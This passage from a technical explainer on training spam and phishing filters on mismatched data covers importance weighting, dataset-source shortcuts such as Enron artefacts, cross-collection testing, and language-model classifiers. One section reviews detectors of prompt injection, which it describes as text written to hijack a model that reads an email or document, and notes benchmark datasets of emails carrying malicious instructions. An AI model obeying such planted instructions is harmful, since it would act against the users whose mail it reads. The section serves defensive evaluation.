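As mail arrives, the program averages existing users' weights with a set estimated from the new inbox alone, giving more influence to the sets that better fit the new messages. A German traveller's weights, for example, soon stop influencing those for an accountant in Houston. Even for an empty inbox, this method outperformed pooling everyone's mail. Bickel and Scheffer say this is because the prior can give little influence to unusual accounts such as the German ones.

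The nine accounts probably overstate how useful sharing would be for a public provider. Seven of them come from one company, so most new users in the test had six colleagues among the existing users. The method also assumes that all users agree about what is spam. That was true by construction in these accounts, but Chang and colleagues found that users disagreed about a substantial share of Hotmail's traffic.

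#### The direction of coverage

Bickel and Scheffer state their coverage condition the wrong way round for weighting. They require that every message that can occur in the labelled data can also occur in the user's inbox. That condition is needed for the labelled data to be a selection from the inbox. Weighting requires instead that every message that can occur in the inbox can also occur in the labelled data. Bickel's later thesis states the condition in this direction.

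In one experiment, Bickel and Scheffer used only the Enron accounts as targets and varied the labelled ham from a random sample of Enron mail to a mixture with no Enron mail. Weighting helped most between these extremes. The benefit shrank when the labelled data contained almost no Enron mail, which they attribute to "gaps", regions of the inbox that have no labelled examples to weight.

#### A partial correction

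The 2006 study also used a weaker correction than its theory required. It set each weight proportional to 1/p, where p is the second classifier's estimate of the probability that a message came from the labelled mixture. This is correct if the classifier compares selected messages with rejected ones, because together they make up the target. But an inbox is a sample of the target itself, so the correct weight is proportional to 1/p − 1, the formula in Bickel's thesis.

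1/p equals 1 + (n_t/n_p) · w(x), where w(x) is the true weight. With 10,500 labelled messages and an inbox of 2,048, this is 1 + 0.195 · w(x). A message with a true weight of 50 would then count about nine times as much as one with a true weight of 0.84, when it should count 59 times as much. With an inbox of 16 messages, the two would count almost equally. The formula may explain part of the individual filter's weakness with small inboxes.

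Bickel repeated the spam test in his thesis with the corrected formula and only 1,000 training messages. The baseline's average AUC was 0.994, and the best version reduced 1 − AUC by about 30 percent when it had many unlabelled messages. Kernel mean matching did about as well. Weights calculated by estimating two distributions separately did not beat the baseline, as Huang and colleagues had warned. Bickel chose the settings using another user's labelled inbox, which a provider might not have.

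In another test, the filters were trained on papers from before 1996 and then had to tell later papers on machine learning from later papers on computer networks. Weights from a second classifier reduced 1 − AUC by up to 15 percent, while kernel mean matching did far worse than no weighting.

### How much data is left after weighting

Weighting changes the mix of a sample without adding any messages to it. Suppose that n independent losses all have the same variance σ². Their plain average has a variance of σ²/n, and their weighted average has a variance of σ² · Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². The *effective sample size* is the number of unweighted examples that would give the same variance:

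n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If all the weights are equal, n_eff = n. In the invented mailbox, a typical sample of 1,000 ham messages from the proxy has the following make-up.

| Kind of ham | Messages | Weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary mail | 949 | 0.843 | 800 | 674 |
| B: newsletters and receipts | 50 | 3 | 150 | 450 |
| C: second language | 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
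| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 3,624 |

The effective sample size is 1,000²/3,624, or about 276. The single second-language message accounts for 69 percent of the sum of squared weights. The filter has to learn about all second-language ham from that one message, which might be a parcel notice.

A sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no second-language ham, and weighting cannot make up for messages that are missing. The effective sample size still rises to about 800 in this case, because the remaining weights are more nearly equal. A developer who used it as a warning sign would therefore be falsely reassured when the sample had no second-language ham. With the original 5,000 ham messages, the chance of having none is 0.7 percent, and about five messages carry the full weight of the second language.

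Collecting more messages of the rare kind is far more effective than weighting the few available. If 49 more second-language ham messages were added to the sample of 1,000, the weight of each such message would fall from 50 to about 1, and the effective sample size would rise from 276 to about 850. The added messages would have to be representative of the user's second-language mail.

Zadrozny recommends *costing* for learning programs that do not accept weights. Costing keeps each training message with a probability proportional to its weight and trains on the messages kept. In the mailbox, it would keep all the second-language ham, 6 percent of the newsletters and receipts, and 1.7 percent of the ordinary ham. That leaves about 20 of the 1,000 messages, so costing draws many such samples and combines the classifiers trained on them.

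Huang and colleagues derive a more pessimistic figure for kernel mean matching. Even with the true weights, their bound on the mismatch between the average features of the weighted proxy and the target is proportional to

√(B²/m + 1/m′),

where B is the largest possible weight. If B = 50, then 10,000 proxy messages count in this bound as only 10,000/50² = 4. The bound is so severe because it allows for the possibility that every message has the largest weight. The effective sample size uses the actual weights, most of which are small. Huang and colleagues also found no improvement from weighting on their smaller datasets, and suggest that it left too few effective examples.

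### Errors in the weights

These calculations treat the weights as known, but estimates of large weights are often poor. Suppose a developer has 300 unlabelled second-language ham messages from the target, and 5 of them entered the labelled sample. The estimated chance of selection is then 1/60, giving a weight of 60 before rescaling. Chance could have put 3 or 7 of them in the sample instead, and the weight would then have been 100 or 43.

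Cortes and colleagues bound the harm that such errors can do. They first show that certain learners are stable, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the loss on any example only slightly. This holds for support vector machines and related methods that penalise complicated classifiers, and a stronger penalty makes them more stable. For weights based on frequencies, the difference in target error between a classifier trained with estimated weights and one trained with perfect weights is then at most proportional to

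B² · √(log m′ / n₀).

Here B is the largest inverse chance of selection, m′ is the number of distinct training examples, and n₀ is the rarest one's count in the unlabelled target sample. Four times as much unlabelled mail would halve the bound. If B doubled, keeping the bound the same would require sixteen times as much mail. The guarantee covers only kinds of message that occur in the training data, and it compares the classifier with one trained using perfect weights, which may itself do poorly with few examples.

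### Weights in large neural networks

Weights affect a classifier only through its losses on the training messages. In the support vector machine's formula, w(xᵢ) multiplies the penalty ξᵢ. If every training message lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, all the penalties are zero and the weights have no effect. Large neural networks come close to this situation because they often classify all their training examples correctly.

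In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights influenced networks early in training, but that the influence faded as training continued. Penalising large network parameters restored some of it.

The shape of the loss explains much of why weights lose their effect as training continues. For a correctly classified example with a large score z, the usual logistic loss is about e^(−z). A network can offset a weight of 50 by raising the example's score by log 50, or about 3.9, which becomes negligible as all the scores grow. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, therefore attribute the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They show that weights keep their effect under losses that fall more slowly, as a power of z. With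 a loss of 1/z², for example, offsetting a weight of 50 requires a score about seven times as high, however large the scores become.

Correct weights may therefore make little difference to a neural-network filter unless the developer also changes the loss or limits the training. If the proxy has five second-language ham messages and the network already classifies them correctly, increasing their weight adds no information about other such messages.

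### Milder corrections

A developer can limit how much large weights shrink the effective sample size by applying them only in part. One way is to raise each weight to a power a between 0 and 1, where a = 0 means no correction and a = 1 means full correction. In the sample of 1,000 ham messages, a = ½ turns the weights 0.84, 3 and 50 into 0.92, 1.7 and 7.1. This raises the effective sample size from 276 to about 930, but second-language ham then carries only 0.7 percent of the total weight, although it makes up 5 percent of the ham in the inbox.

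The best power depends on how misspecified the model is, how large the weights are and how noisy the labels are, none of which the developer knows exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a model for each of many powers and average the models. They choose the proportions using labelled proxy data and unlabelled target data. If the model is misspecified, the average does as well as the best possible mixture of the same models in the limit of large samples. If the model is well-specified, a suitable penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit, in line with Shimodaira's result. The theory covers linear models that predict numbers and assumes that the true weights have an upper limit.

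#### Weights without an upper limit

Some distributions have no largest weight. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give an example in which the proxy is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log x, so that the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. Their method first estimates the *relative* ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of target and proxy. In an equal mixture, the relative ratio is

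φ(x) = 2w(x)/(w(x) + 1),

which can never exceed 2. It is twice the output c(x) of a second classifier trained on groups of equal size. The method then caps the estimate just below its maximum and converts it back into an ordinary weight.

The conversion magnifies errors. A weight of 50 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.961, but an estimate of this ratio that is 1 percent too low gives a weight of 33, and one that is 1 percent too high gives 101. The method therefore needs a cap, which rises with the amount of unlabelled data.

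Liu and colleagues prove that the final predictor can learn nearly as fast as if the weights were known, but only with much more unlabelled than labelled data. In the least smooth case they consider, the number of unlabelled examples must grow as the square of the number of labelled ones. They argue that this is realistic because unlabelled text is easy to collect. But a single user's inbox is limited, and it changes while the messages accumulate. The theory also requires coverage, because each message must have a finite weight, even if the weights have no common upper limit.

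#### Weights on learned features

A collection and an inbox differ in many ways that have nothing to do with whether a message is spam, such as the name of the user's employer. Weights estimated from the full text also correct for these differences, which reduces the effective sample size. Jiao and colleagues instead train a neural network to reduce each message to a few features that predict the label, and then estimate weights from those features. Messages with the same features get the same weight, the average of their full-text weights, which removes the irrelevant variation.

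The potential gain is large. Their bounds on the error fall with the number of examples n as n^(−b/(2b + k)), where b measures the smoothness of the functions being learned and k is the number of features. With b = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data for 10 features and 2⁵⁰² times as much for 1,000. These are upper limits on the error, so a real filter with 1,000 words may do better. In experiments on six datasets, combining learned features and weights gave the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

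The gain depends on features that keep everything relevant to the label. In the invented mailbox, a network that kept only the language would give all second-language mail the average weight, (100 × 1 + 5 × 50)/105 = 3.3, as would a second classifier whose only input was the language. A network that learns its features from the proxy gets little training signal to distinguish second-language ham from spam, because the proxy contains only five examples of that ham.

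### Preparing for the worst case

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, argue that weighting the training losses has good properties with unlimited data but leads to large estimation errors when the sample is small and the selection bias is strong. They instead use a *minimax* method, which chooses the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over all label probabilities that agree with certain statistics of the proxy data, such as how often a word occurs in spam. The method needs accurate estimates of those statistics. Beyond that, it assumes as little as possible about the labels, though the developer can add assumptions about how the proxy's patterns extend to the target.

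When the proxy statistics place no constraint on the label of a kind of message, the safest probability of spam is one half, because a confident prediction either way might be badly wrong. An ordinary logistic regression can still give such a message a probability near 0 or 1.

This caution is useful when blocking ham is worse than delivering spam. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the filter delivers any message it gives a spam probability of 0.5. A robust filter would therefore tend to deliver unfamiliar second-language ham, but also unfamiliar spam.

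## Filters that learn which collection a message came from

Importance weights help little when the ham and the spam come from different places, because the two classes then differ in ways that have nothing to do with spam. Suppose a developer takes 5,000 ham messages from one company's archive and 5,000 spam messages from a spam trap. Each source contains only one class, so any clue to a message's source also reveals its label, such as the company's name, a date, or a stray character left by the program that exported the archive. A filter can therefore score well by recognising the collection while learning very little about spam.

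Suppose the company's name occurs in 30 percent of the ham and 0.1 percent of the spam. A message containing the name is then ham with odds of 300 to 1. In a stranger's inbox, the name is about equally rare in ham and spam, so it is not evidence for either. A held-out test does not reveal this problem because its messages come from the same archive and spam trap as the training data.

A stranger's ham looks more like spam to the filter mainly because it lacks the archive's marks. In the training data, 99.9 percent of spam and 70 percent of ham lack the company's name, so its absence favours spam by 1.43 to 1. One such factor has little effect, but if the archive has ten marks of this kind, a naive Bayes filter that also counts missing words multiplies the ten factors and gets odds of 35 to 1 in favour of spam from the missing marks alone.

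In the invented mailbox, the filter blocks 0.1 percent of ordinary ham in both proxy and target. Suppose instead that all the ordinary ham in the proxy comes from one company, and that the filter would block 2 percent of it without that company's marks. The proxy test still gives a false positive rate of 0.25 percent. In the owner's inbox, which lacks the marks, the rate is

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049,

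or 4.9 percent, compared with 3.4 percent before. A developer who reweighted the proxy test by kind of ham would still get 3.4 percent, because the added errors come from a difference within one kind.

### The marks of the Enron archive

Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, report a filter that relied partly on words tied to the source of its training mail. They combined three public datasets into 53,973 emails and trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a message but rare in the rest of the collection. The filter correctly classified 95.41 percent of the fifth of the emails held out for testing. Its strongest signs of legitimate mail included "enron" (with a weight of −5.42), "vince" (−4.87) and "houston" (−3.41). Enron had its headquarters in Houston, and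 Vince is presumably one of its employees. "Meeting", a more plausible sign of ordinary office mail, had a weight of −3.12.

If each of the three words has a TF-IDF value of 0.2 in a message, together they divide the odds of phishing by e^(0.2 × 13.7), or about 15. The same message from another company would not get this reduction.

Chakravorty and colleagues recognise the three words as traces of the Enron archive and suggest that future systems filter out such vocabulary. This works only for traces that somebody notices. They do not list "language" as a trace, although its weight, −4.23, is larger in magnitude than that of "houston". The word is an odd sign of legitimate mail unless some of the ham came from a source like the linguistics list behind Ling-Spam.

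A filter that ignores ordinary words may still learn which collection a message came from. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares parts of a message, such as the sender's domain and the domains of its links. They tested it by cross-validation on 29,142 emails. Only one of the source collections, SpamAssassin, supplied both classes.

| Source | What it supplied | Share classified correctly |
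|---|---|---|
| Enron | Ham only | 99.7% |
| Nazario archive | Phishing only | 99.1% |
| Phishing Pot | Phishing only | 98.9% |
| SpamAssassin | Ham | 89.1% |
| SpamAssassin | Spam | 73.4% |

The false positive rate was thus 0.3 percent on Enron ham and 11 percent on SpamAssassin ham. SpamAssassin supplied 22 percent of the ham and, by these figures, about 90 percent of the false positives. A detector that partly recognises sources could be expected to produce this pattern, since knowing that a message came from SpamAssassin does not determine its label. But SpamAssassin's mail is also older and more commercial than the phishing archives, and may just be harder to classify. Shang and colleagues attribute the errors to that difference, but concede that their cross-validation may overestimate performance if source and label are correlated.

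### How easily a program can name the source

One way to check for such marks is to train a second classifier to predict the collection instead of the label. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, did this with six public collections. Four contain both classes: CEAS 2008, Enron with added spam, Ling-Spam and SpamAssassin. The Nazario archive and a set of "Nigerian" fraud letters contain only malicious mail. Logistic regression identified the right collection from the words alone for 97.2 percent of messages, and a linear support vector machine did so for 98.1 percent.

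A spam filter could in principle ignore the marks even when this check gives a high score, so Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan inspected their phishing filters' most influential features and measured the effect of masking some of them. The filters relied partly on names specific to a collection, dates, web domains and remnants of headers.

### Testing on a collection the filter has never seen

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains a classifier on all the collections D₁ to D_K except one, Dᵢ, tests it on Dᵢ, and repeats this for every i. The classifier cannot use the marks of Dᵢ, because it has never seen them, and the marks it learned from the other collections may make it less accurate.

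The procedure treats each collection as one draw from a population of possible sources, and the user's inbox as the next draw. The number of collections therefore limits the precision of the average more than the number of messages does, and six collections are a small sample even if they contain many thousands of emails.

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan found that filters trained on a single collection gave erratic results on the others. Training on five and testing on the sixth gave steadier results. Logistic regression had an F1 between 0.82 and 0.90 on the unseen collection, and the support vector machine between 0.76 and 0.89. These ranges need some care because precision is always 1 on a collection with no ham. An F1 of 0.82 on such a collection corresponds to a recall of 0.69 and gives no information about false positives.

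The area under the ROC curve is undefined for a collection with only malicious or only legitimate messages, since it is computed from pairs of one of each. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, had this problem with the same six collections. Their logistic regression on words had an accuracy of 98.5 percent on a random split, but they tested only a much simpler model on unseen collections. That model counts words from hand-made lists for themes such as urgency, trust and greed.

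The first version of that model used 14 themes. Hamid and colleagues suspected that three of them indicated which collection a message came from. Technical discussion, for example, occurred almost exclusively in legitimate mail. Removing the three lowered the AUC in cross-validation from 0.83 to about 0.75, but both versions averaged 0.71 on unseen collections. The three themes had therefore raised the cross-validation score without improving average performance on new collections. Results varied widely between collections. Without the three themes, the AUC was 0.62 on CEAS and 0.84 on Ling-Spam. The average of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.05 because it is based on only four such values, even though more than 69,000 messages were used to compute them.

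Even where the model's ranking of messages carried over to another collection, its default threshold caught only 29 percent of the Nazario phishing mail. On a random split, the model caught 86 percent of malicious mail but also flagged 46 percent of legitimate mail. Hamid and colleagues also found words from their "fear" list, such as "risk", "problem" and "error", more often in legitimate mail. They suspect that these words are typical of office mail in general, much of which came from Enron.

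#### When the share of phishing changes too

A new source usually also has a different share of malicious mail. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan simulated this change separately and found that the damage depended on its direction. Filters trained on mail with little phishing kept high precision where phishing was common, but they missed much more of it and their probabilities became less accurate. Filters trained on mostly phishing kept high recall at a fixed threshold but lost much of it when the number of alerts was limited.

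To see why the limit matters, suppose a filter catches 95 percent of phishing and flags 3 percent of legitimate mail. Among 10,000 messages with 100 phishing attempts, it raises 95 correct alerts and 297 false ones. If the security staff can read only 100 alerts a day, they have to raise the threshold until only 100 remain, and each legitimate message among those takes the place of a phishing attempt. The label-shift correction can't help, because it doesn't change how the messages are ranked, so the top 100 stay the same.

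### Near-perfect at home, poor elsewhere

In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) tested how well phishing detectors trained on one collection work on others. They trained six kinds of model on each of eight datasets, tested each trained model on all eight, and repeated the experiment five times. Two of the datasets, second versions of Enron and Ling-Spam, served as a check. Logistic regression trained on CEAS had an F1 of 0.98 on CEAS and between 0.27 and 0.68 on the others. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, generally did better on datasets it wasn't trained on. Trained on TREC, it scored 0.99 there and at least 0.84 on every other dataset except a recent collection by Chataut and colleagues, where it scored 0.56.

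Most filters trained on Chataut had an F1 of 1.00 on that collection. On the other collections, they scored almost exactly what a program would score by flagging every message. Such a program has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of messages that are phishing, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p).

| Tested on | Share of phishing | F1 if everything is flagged | Logistic regression trained on Chataut | DistilBERT trained on Chataut |
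|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | 56% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Enron | 47% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Ling-Spam | 16% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| SpamAssassin | 29% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| TREC | 45% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Different error rates can produce the same F1, but agreement this close on five collections makes another explanation unlikely. A filter with a perfect score on its own data was apparently blocking nearly all the legitimate mail from other collections. An F1 of 0.72 on CEAS looks mediocre, but the false positive rate there was close to 100 percent.

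Pajola and colleagues also trained on seven datasets and tested on the eighth. DistilBERT scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the Enron and Ling-Spam datasets, but only 0.46 on SpamAssassin and 0.60 on Chataut. When one version of Enron or Ling-Spam was held out, the other version was still in the training data, so the high scores don't show that the model can handle new sources. TREC's 2005 collection also contains Enron mail, which makes it harder still to separate the training and test data cleanly.

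To avoid the old collections, they used a language model to invent companies and employees and then write mail for them. The resulting dataset, E-PhishLLM, has 16,616 messages in English, Italian and German, half of them phishing. The detectors did much worse on it than on the older datasets. A later paper, *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2026), puts the loss of accuracy for classical models at up to 40 percentage points. Because the same model generated both classes, the author of a message no longer reveals its label. But the loss of accuracy has several possible causes, since the new mail also differs from the old in language, period and style.

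#### Test sets that repeat the flaw

Testing a filter on an unfamiliar dataset does not show whether it has merely learned to tell collections apart if the ham and spam in that dataset also come from separate collections. In *AURA*, Berjawi and colleagues (2026) evaluated an email threat detector on two datasets described as out-of-distribution. One combines 3,000 phishing messages from the Nazario archive with 3,000 ham messages from Enron. The other combines 39,439 messages from a spam trap with the same number from Enron. All the malicious mail dates from 2015 to 2025, while the Enron mail is from around the turn of the century, so a program that could only tell old mail from new would score perfectly on both datasets.

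*CyberCane* (2026) addresses part of the problem with a more careful design, which excludes compilations that repackage other collections and removes test messages that closely resemble any message in the training data. These steps stop a detector from scoring well by matching copies, but they do not by themselves remove the features that identify a source that supplies only one class.

### The same fault in detectors of malicious prompts

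The most detailed study of the gap between the two kinds of test, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), examines classifiers for a related problem, detecting prompt injection and other harmful requests. Prompt injection is text written to hijack a language model that reads it, for example in an email or document. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples in total. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five, including Enron, are entirely benign.

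The main classifier is a logistic regression whose inputs are the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processes the text. Its AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Across four language models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a text came from was 89.1 percent accurate using the same activations, and 96.6 percent accurate using a sparser set of features that another network had extracted from the model.

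Part of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin combined the results. AUC can't be calculated for a single-class dataset, so Fomin calculated the 0.912 from the pooled predictions of all the held-out tests. This means comparing scores from classifiers with different training sets, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The accuracies for individual datasets don't have this problem, and they also fell.

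| Dataset | Accuracy on its held-out test split | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron's emails are all benign, so the false positive rate is one minus the accuracy. It rose from 0.8 to 17.4 percent, though the two columns use somewhat different samples. The make-up of the benchmark suggests a reason. The other benign datasets are largely questions and instructions for chatbots, while two of the attack datasets consist wholly or partly of emails containing malicious instructions. Without Enron, nearly all the emails left in training are malicious, so the email format becomes a sign of attack.

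Holding out Enron removes the main supply of legitimate email, which a developer would keep when training a finished product. The test can therefore underestimate how well the filter would handle new office mail that resembles Enron's. It can also overestimate performance because, as Fomin warns, it understates the gap when the datasets were built in the same way. In an additional test, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, which both contain direct harmful requests, was 71.1 percent when one of them remained in training and 44.6 percent when Fomin held out both.

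#### Why mixed datasets did not close the gap

The gap also appeared in datasets with both classes, so single-class datasets were not the whole problem. On five mixed datasets, accuracy was on average 12.5 points higher in cross-validation than with the dataset held out. Fomin left out a sixth, BIPIA, because 95 percent of it is malicious. Including it would have raised the figure to 41.1 points.

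A dataset with both classes can still have marks that separate them if its makers wrote or gathered the attacks one way and the harmless examples another. Fomin also found features that occur in many datasets but predict the label only because of the particular mixture of datasets. One of these features lost 97 percent of its weight when a single dataset was removed from the training set. New datasets also contain kinds of attack that the others lack, and a classifier can miss those even without using a shortcut. The 12.5 points include all of these effects.

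Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features identified in one classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Seven standard repairs did little better.

| Repair | Change in held-out performance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training the features to hide the dataset's identity | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
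| Weighting examples by 1/(size of their dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the square root of that | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 |
| Switching off shortcut features (in a second model, Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Reweighting the messages failed because it doesn't change their labels. If every Enron message is benign, the features that identify Enron messages predict the label just as well at any weight. Deleting the directions that identify the collection breaks that link, but it also discards useful information. About 9 percent of the attack detector's weight lay in the 16 deleted directions, compared with 0.4 percent for 16 random ones. Deleting the identifying directions raised detection by 21 points on one attack dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, while deleting random directions made almost no difference.

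Fomin tuned the repairs reasonably but not exhaustively, so better versions may exist. A more direct remedy is to collect both classes from the same inboxes, as TREC did for its 2007 collection.

### Fine-tuned language models

Developers often fine-tune large language models, which means continuing their training on labelled examples. This can make a model depend on the quirks of one mail archive, even though it has already been trained on far more text than any mail collection contains. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection...* (2025) fine-tuned several models on 2,500 phishing messages from the Nazario archive, dated 2015 to 2024, and 2,500 ham messages from Enron. Source and period both match the label exactly, so nothing in the training data favours learning about phishing over learning to recognise Enron messages.

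Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad training in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, a "specialist" on Enron mail with added spam and a "generalist" on Enron, SpamAssassin and a newer phishing collection.

| Model | Specialist, F1 on Enron | Generalist, F1 on all three collections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
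| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.81 | 0.84 |

They conclude that varied data helps a model generalise if its architecture can make use of it, but the design does not establish this. The two columns come from different test sets, so a difference between them may reflect the test as much as the training. The generalists also saw all three collections in training, so a score of 0.91 on held-out messages from those collections could come from real knowledge of spam, from recognising the three sources, or from both. Testing on a fourth collection would help separate these explanations.

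Some of the Gemma generalist's errors do suggest a shortcut. Bobe and colleagues examined them using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a decision. The model had passed a professional newsletter labelled spam, largely because words such as "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". They believe the model had learned to treat the formal style of Enron's office mail as a sign of legitimacy. They chose the examples by hand, so the analysis does not show how often this happens.

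They also used the same model to check the labels. Its confident predictions differed from 17 percent of the labels in Enron and 22 percent in the phishing collection, but only about 1 percent in SpamAssassin. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. For example, a classic advance-fee letter is labeled legitimate. But nobody checked most of the mismatches, and a model that has learned a shortcut will also misclassify correctly labeled messages where the shortcut fails.

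### Language models without further training

A developer can also describe the task to a language model and have it classify messages without giving it any labelled mail. There is then no training set from the developer whose marks the model could pick up. Pajola and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. On seven of the eight datasets, both models were far steadier than the trained filters, with F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.95. On Chataut they scored 0.53 and 0.56, where flagging every message would have scored 0.89. Pajola and colleagues suspect either that this collection is very unlike the others or that some of its labels are wrong.

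The models' original training data may have included these collections, perhaps with their labels, which could also explain the steady scores. Most of the collections have been public for well over a decade. Toth and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing public mail with mail that had never been published. They gathered 300 messages from private and company inboxes and 3,000 from public collections, and had a language model write six variants of each, for 23,100 messages in all. Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro then sorted them into phishing, spam and valid mail.

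Qwen did markedly worse on the private messages than on the public ones, while Gemini did about equally well on both. Toth and colleagues take Qwen's drop as a strong symptom of contamination, meaning that the public mail was in its training data. But the private mail is also newer and comes from different people, so it may simply have been harder for Qwen to classify. Gemini's similar results on both sets are some evidence against this explanation, though a stronger model might do well on mail that is too hard for a weaker one. Separating the two explanations would require private and public mail of the same age and kind.

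The two models also made different mistakes when given only the subject and body. Gemini labeled 398 valid messages as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen, but labeled only 33 phishing messages as valid, compared with 1,190 for Qwen. Both labeled thousands of spam messages as valid, though what counts as spam depends partly on the recipient's preferences, as with gray mail.

When the models also saw the sender, links and attachment names, Gemini's false alarms on valid mail fell from 398 to 215. This improvement is hard to interpret because the instructions for writing the variants allowed only deceptive or invented web domains in phishing mail, but permitted real company domains in spam and valid mail. A model that recognises real domains therefore has an advantage that it would partly lose against phishing sent from a hijacked company account. A language model had also filled in missing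 links in the public messages under the same rules.

A simpler problem with labelling messages by source is that some labels can be wrong, which can mislead the evaluation. Gemini repeatedly classified one message from the Nazario archive as not phishing. Toth and colleagues investigated and found that it was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, labelled as phishing only because everything in that archive is.

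When a language model classifies text without training data, the wording of the prompt partly serves as the threshold. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four prompts for detecting hidden instructions. The most cautious prompt caught 11 percent of the attacks and flagged 1.4 percent of harmless text. A prompt that cast the model as a security analyst caught 93 percent but flagged 18.9 percent, including 91 percent of the harmless emails in one dataset. A prompt chosen on one collection may therefore not suit the next, as with an ordinary threshold.

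Tests with newer models have not yet settled the question. In November 2026, *JEV vs. LLMs* compared Jev with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick, none of them trained further for the task. The 1,500 records contained no message text, only the sender, the subject line and summary facts such as the number of spelling mistakes. All the records came from one dataset, so the results don't show how the models would perform on mail from another source.

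## Why legitimate mail is scarce in training, and what the filter learns from that

A developer who takes both classes from the same inboxes avoids teaching the filter to tell one collection from another, but may still have too little ham, because some inboxes receive hardly any. In 2003 a user of SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from its owner's mail, wrote that apart from mailing lists he got virtually no ham and hundreds of spam messages a day, although the few ham messages were important. He had trained the filter on 40-odd ham messages and 150 spam. Peters (2003) replied in *Experimental Ham/Spam imbalance setting* that the developers had never studied training sets of under 200 messages, and guessed that this one was too small for a statistical filter to do a great job.

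### Too little ham, or too little of one kind

Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* distinguishes rare classes from rare cases. A rare class has few examples overall, such as the 41 images with oil slicks in a set of 937 satellite images. A rare case is a small, distinct group within a class, and even a common class can contain rare cases. A training set can therefore have plenty of ham but very little of a particular kind.

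To see why the difference matters, suppose two developers train filters for the invented mailbox, where half the mail is spam. One uses 200 ham and 2,000 spam messages, drawn at random from each class in the owner's inbox. The other uses the proxy collection, with 5,000 messages of each class.

| | Ham scarce overall | Second-language ham scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Ham and spam in training | 200 and 2,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 |
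| Second-language ham and spam | 10 and 40 | 5 and 100 |
| Odds that second-language mail is spam | 4 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Odds after correcting the share of spam | 0.4 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| True odds in the inbox | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |

The label-shift correction fixes the first developer's odds by dividing them by ten. It doesn't help the second developer, whose training set already has the right share of spam.

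Weiss also distinguishes relative from absolute rarity. A class that makes up one percent of the data has ten examples in a thousand records but 100,000 in ten million. The first developer's corrected odds are right on average, but they are based on ten ham messages, and another sample might easily have contained seven or thirteen.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Without the label-shift correction, the first developer's filter overstates the odds of spam tenfold. At a threshold of 0.5, it therefore blocks messages whose true probability of being spam is as low as 9 percent.

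Training for accuracy can favour ignoring the rare class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a method for creating artificial examples of rare classes, cites a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97 percent accurate, while always predicting the common class was 97.68 percent accurate.

Moving the threshold is an easy and well-tested remedy. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) cites a trial on 138 drug-discovery datasets in which automatic threshold selection helped most classifiers, and a 2024 comparison that found threshold adjustment more consistently effective than class weights or SMOTE. But the same threshold applies to every message. To deliver second-language mail that the filter gives 20-to-1 odds of being spam, the second developer would have to raise the threshold above 0.952, which would also let through all spam that scores below the new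 threshold.

### The cost calculation on the wrong sample

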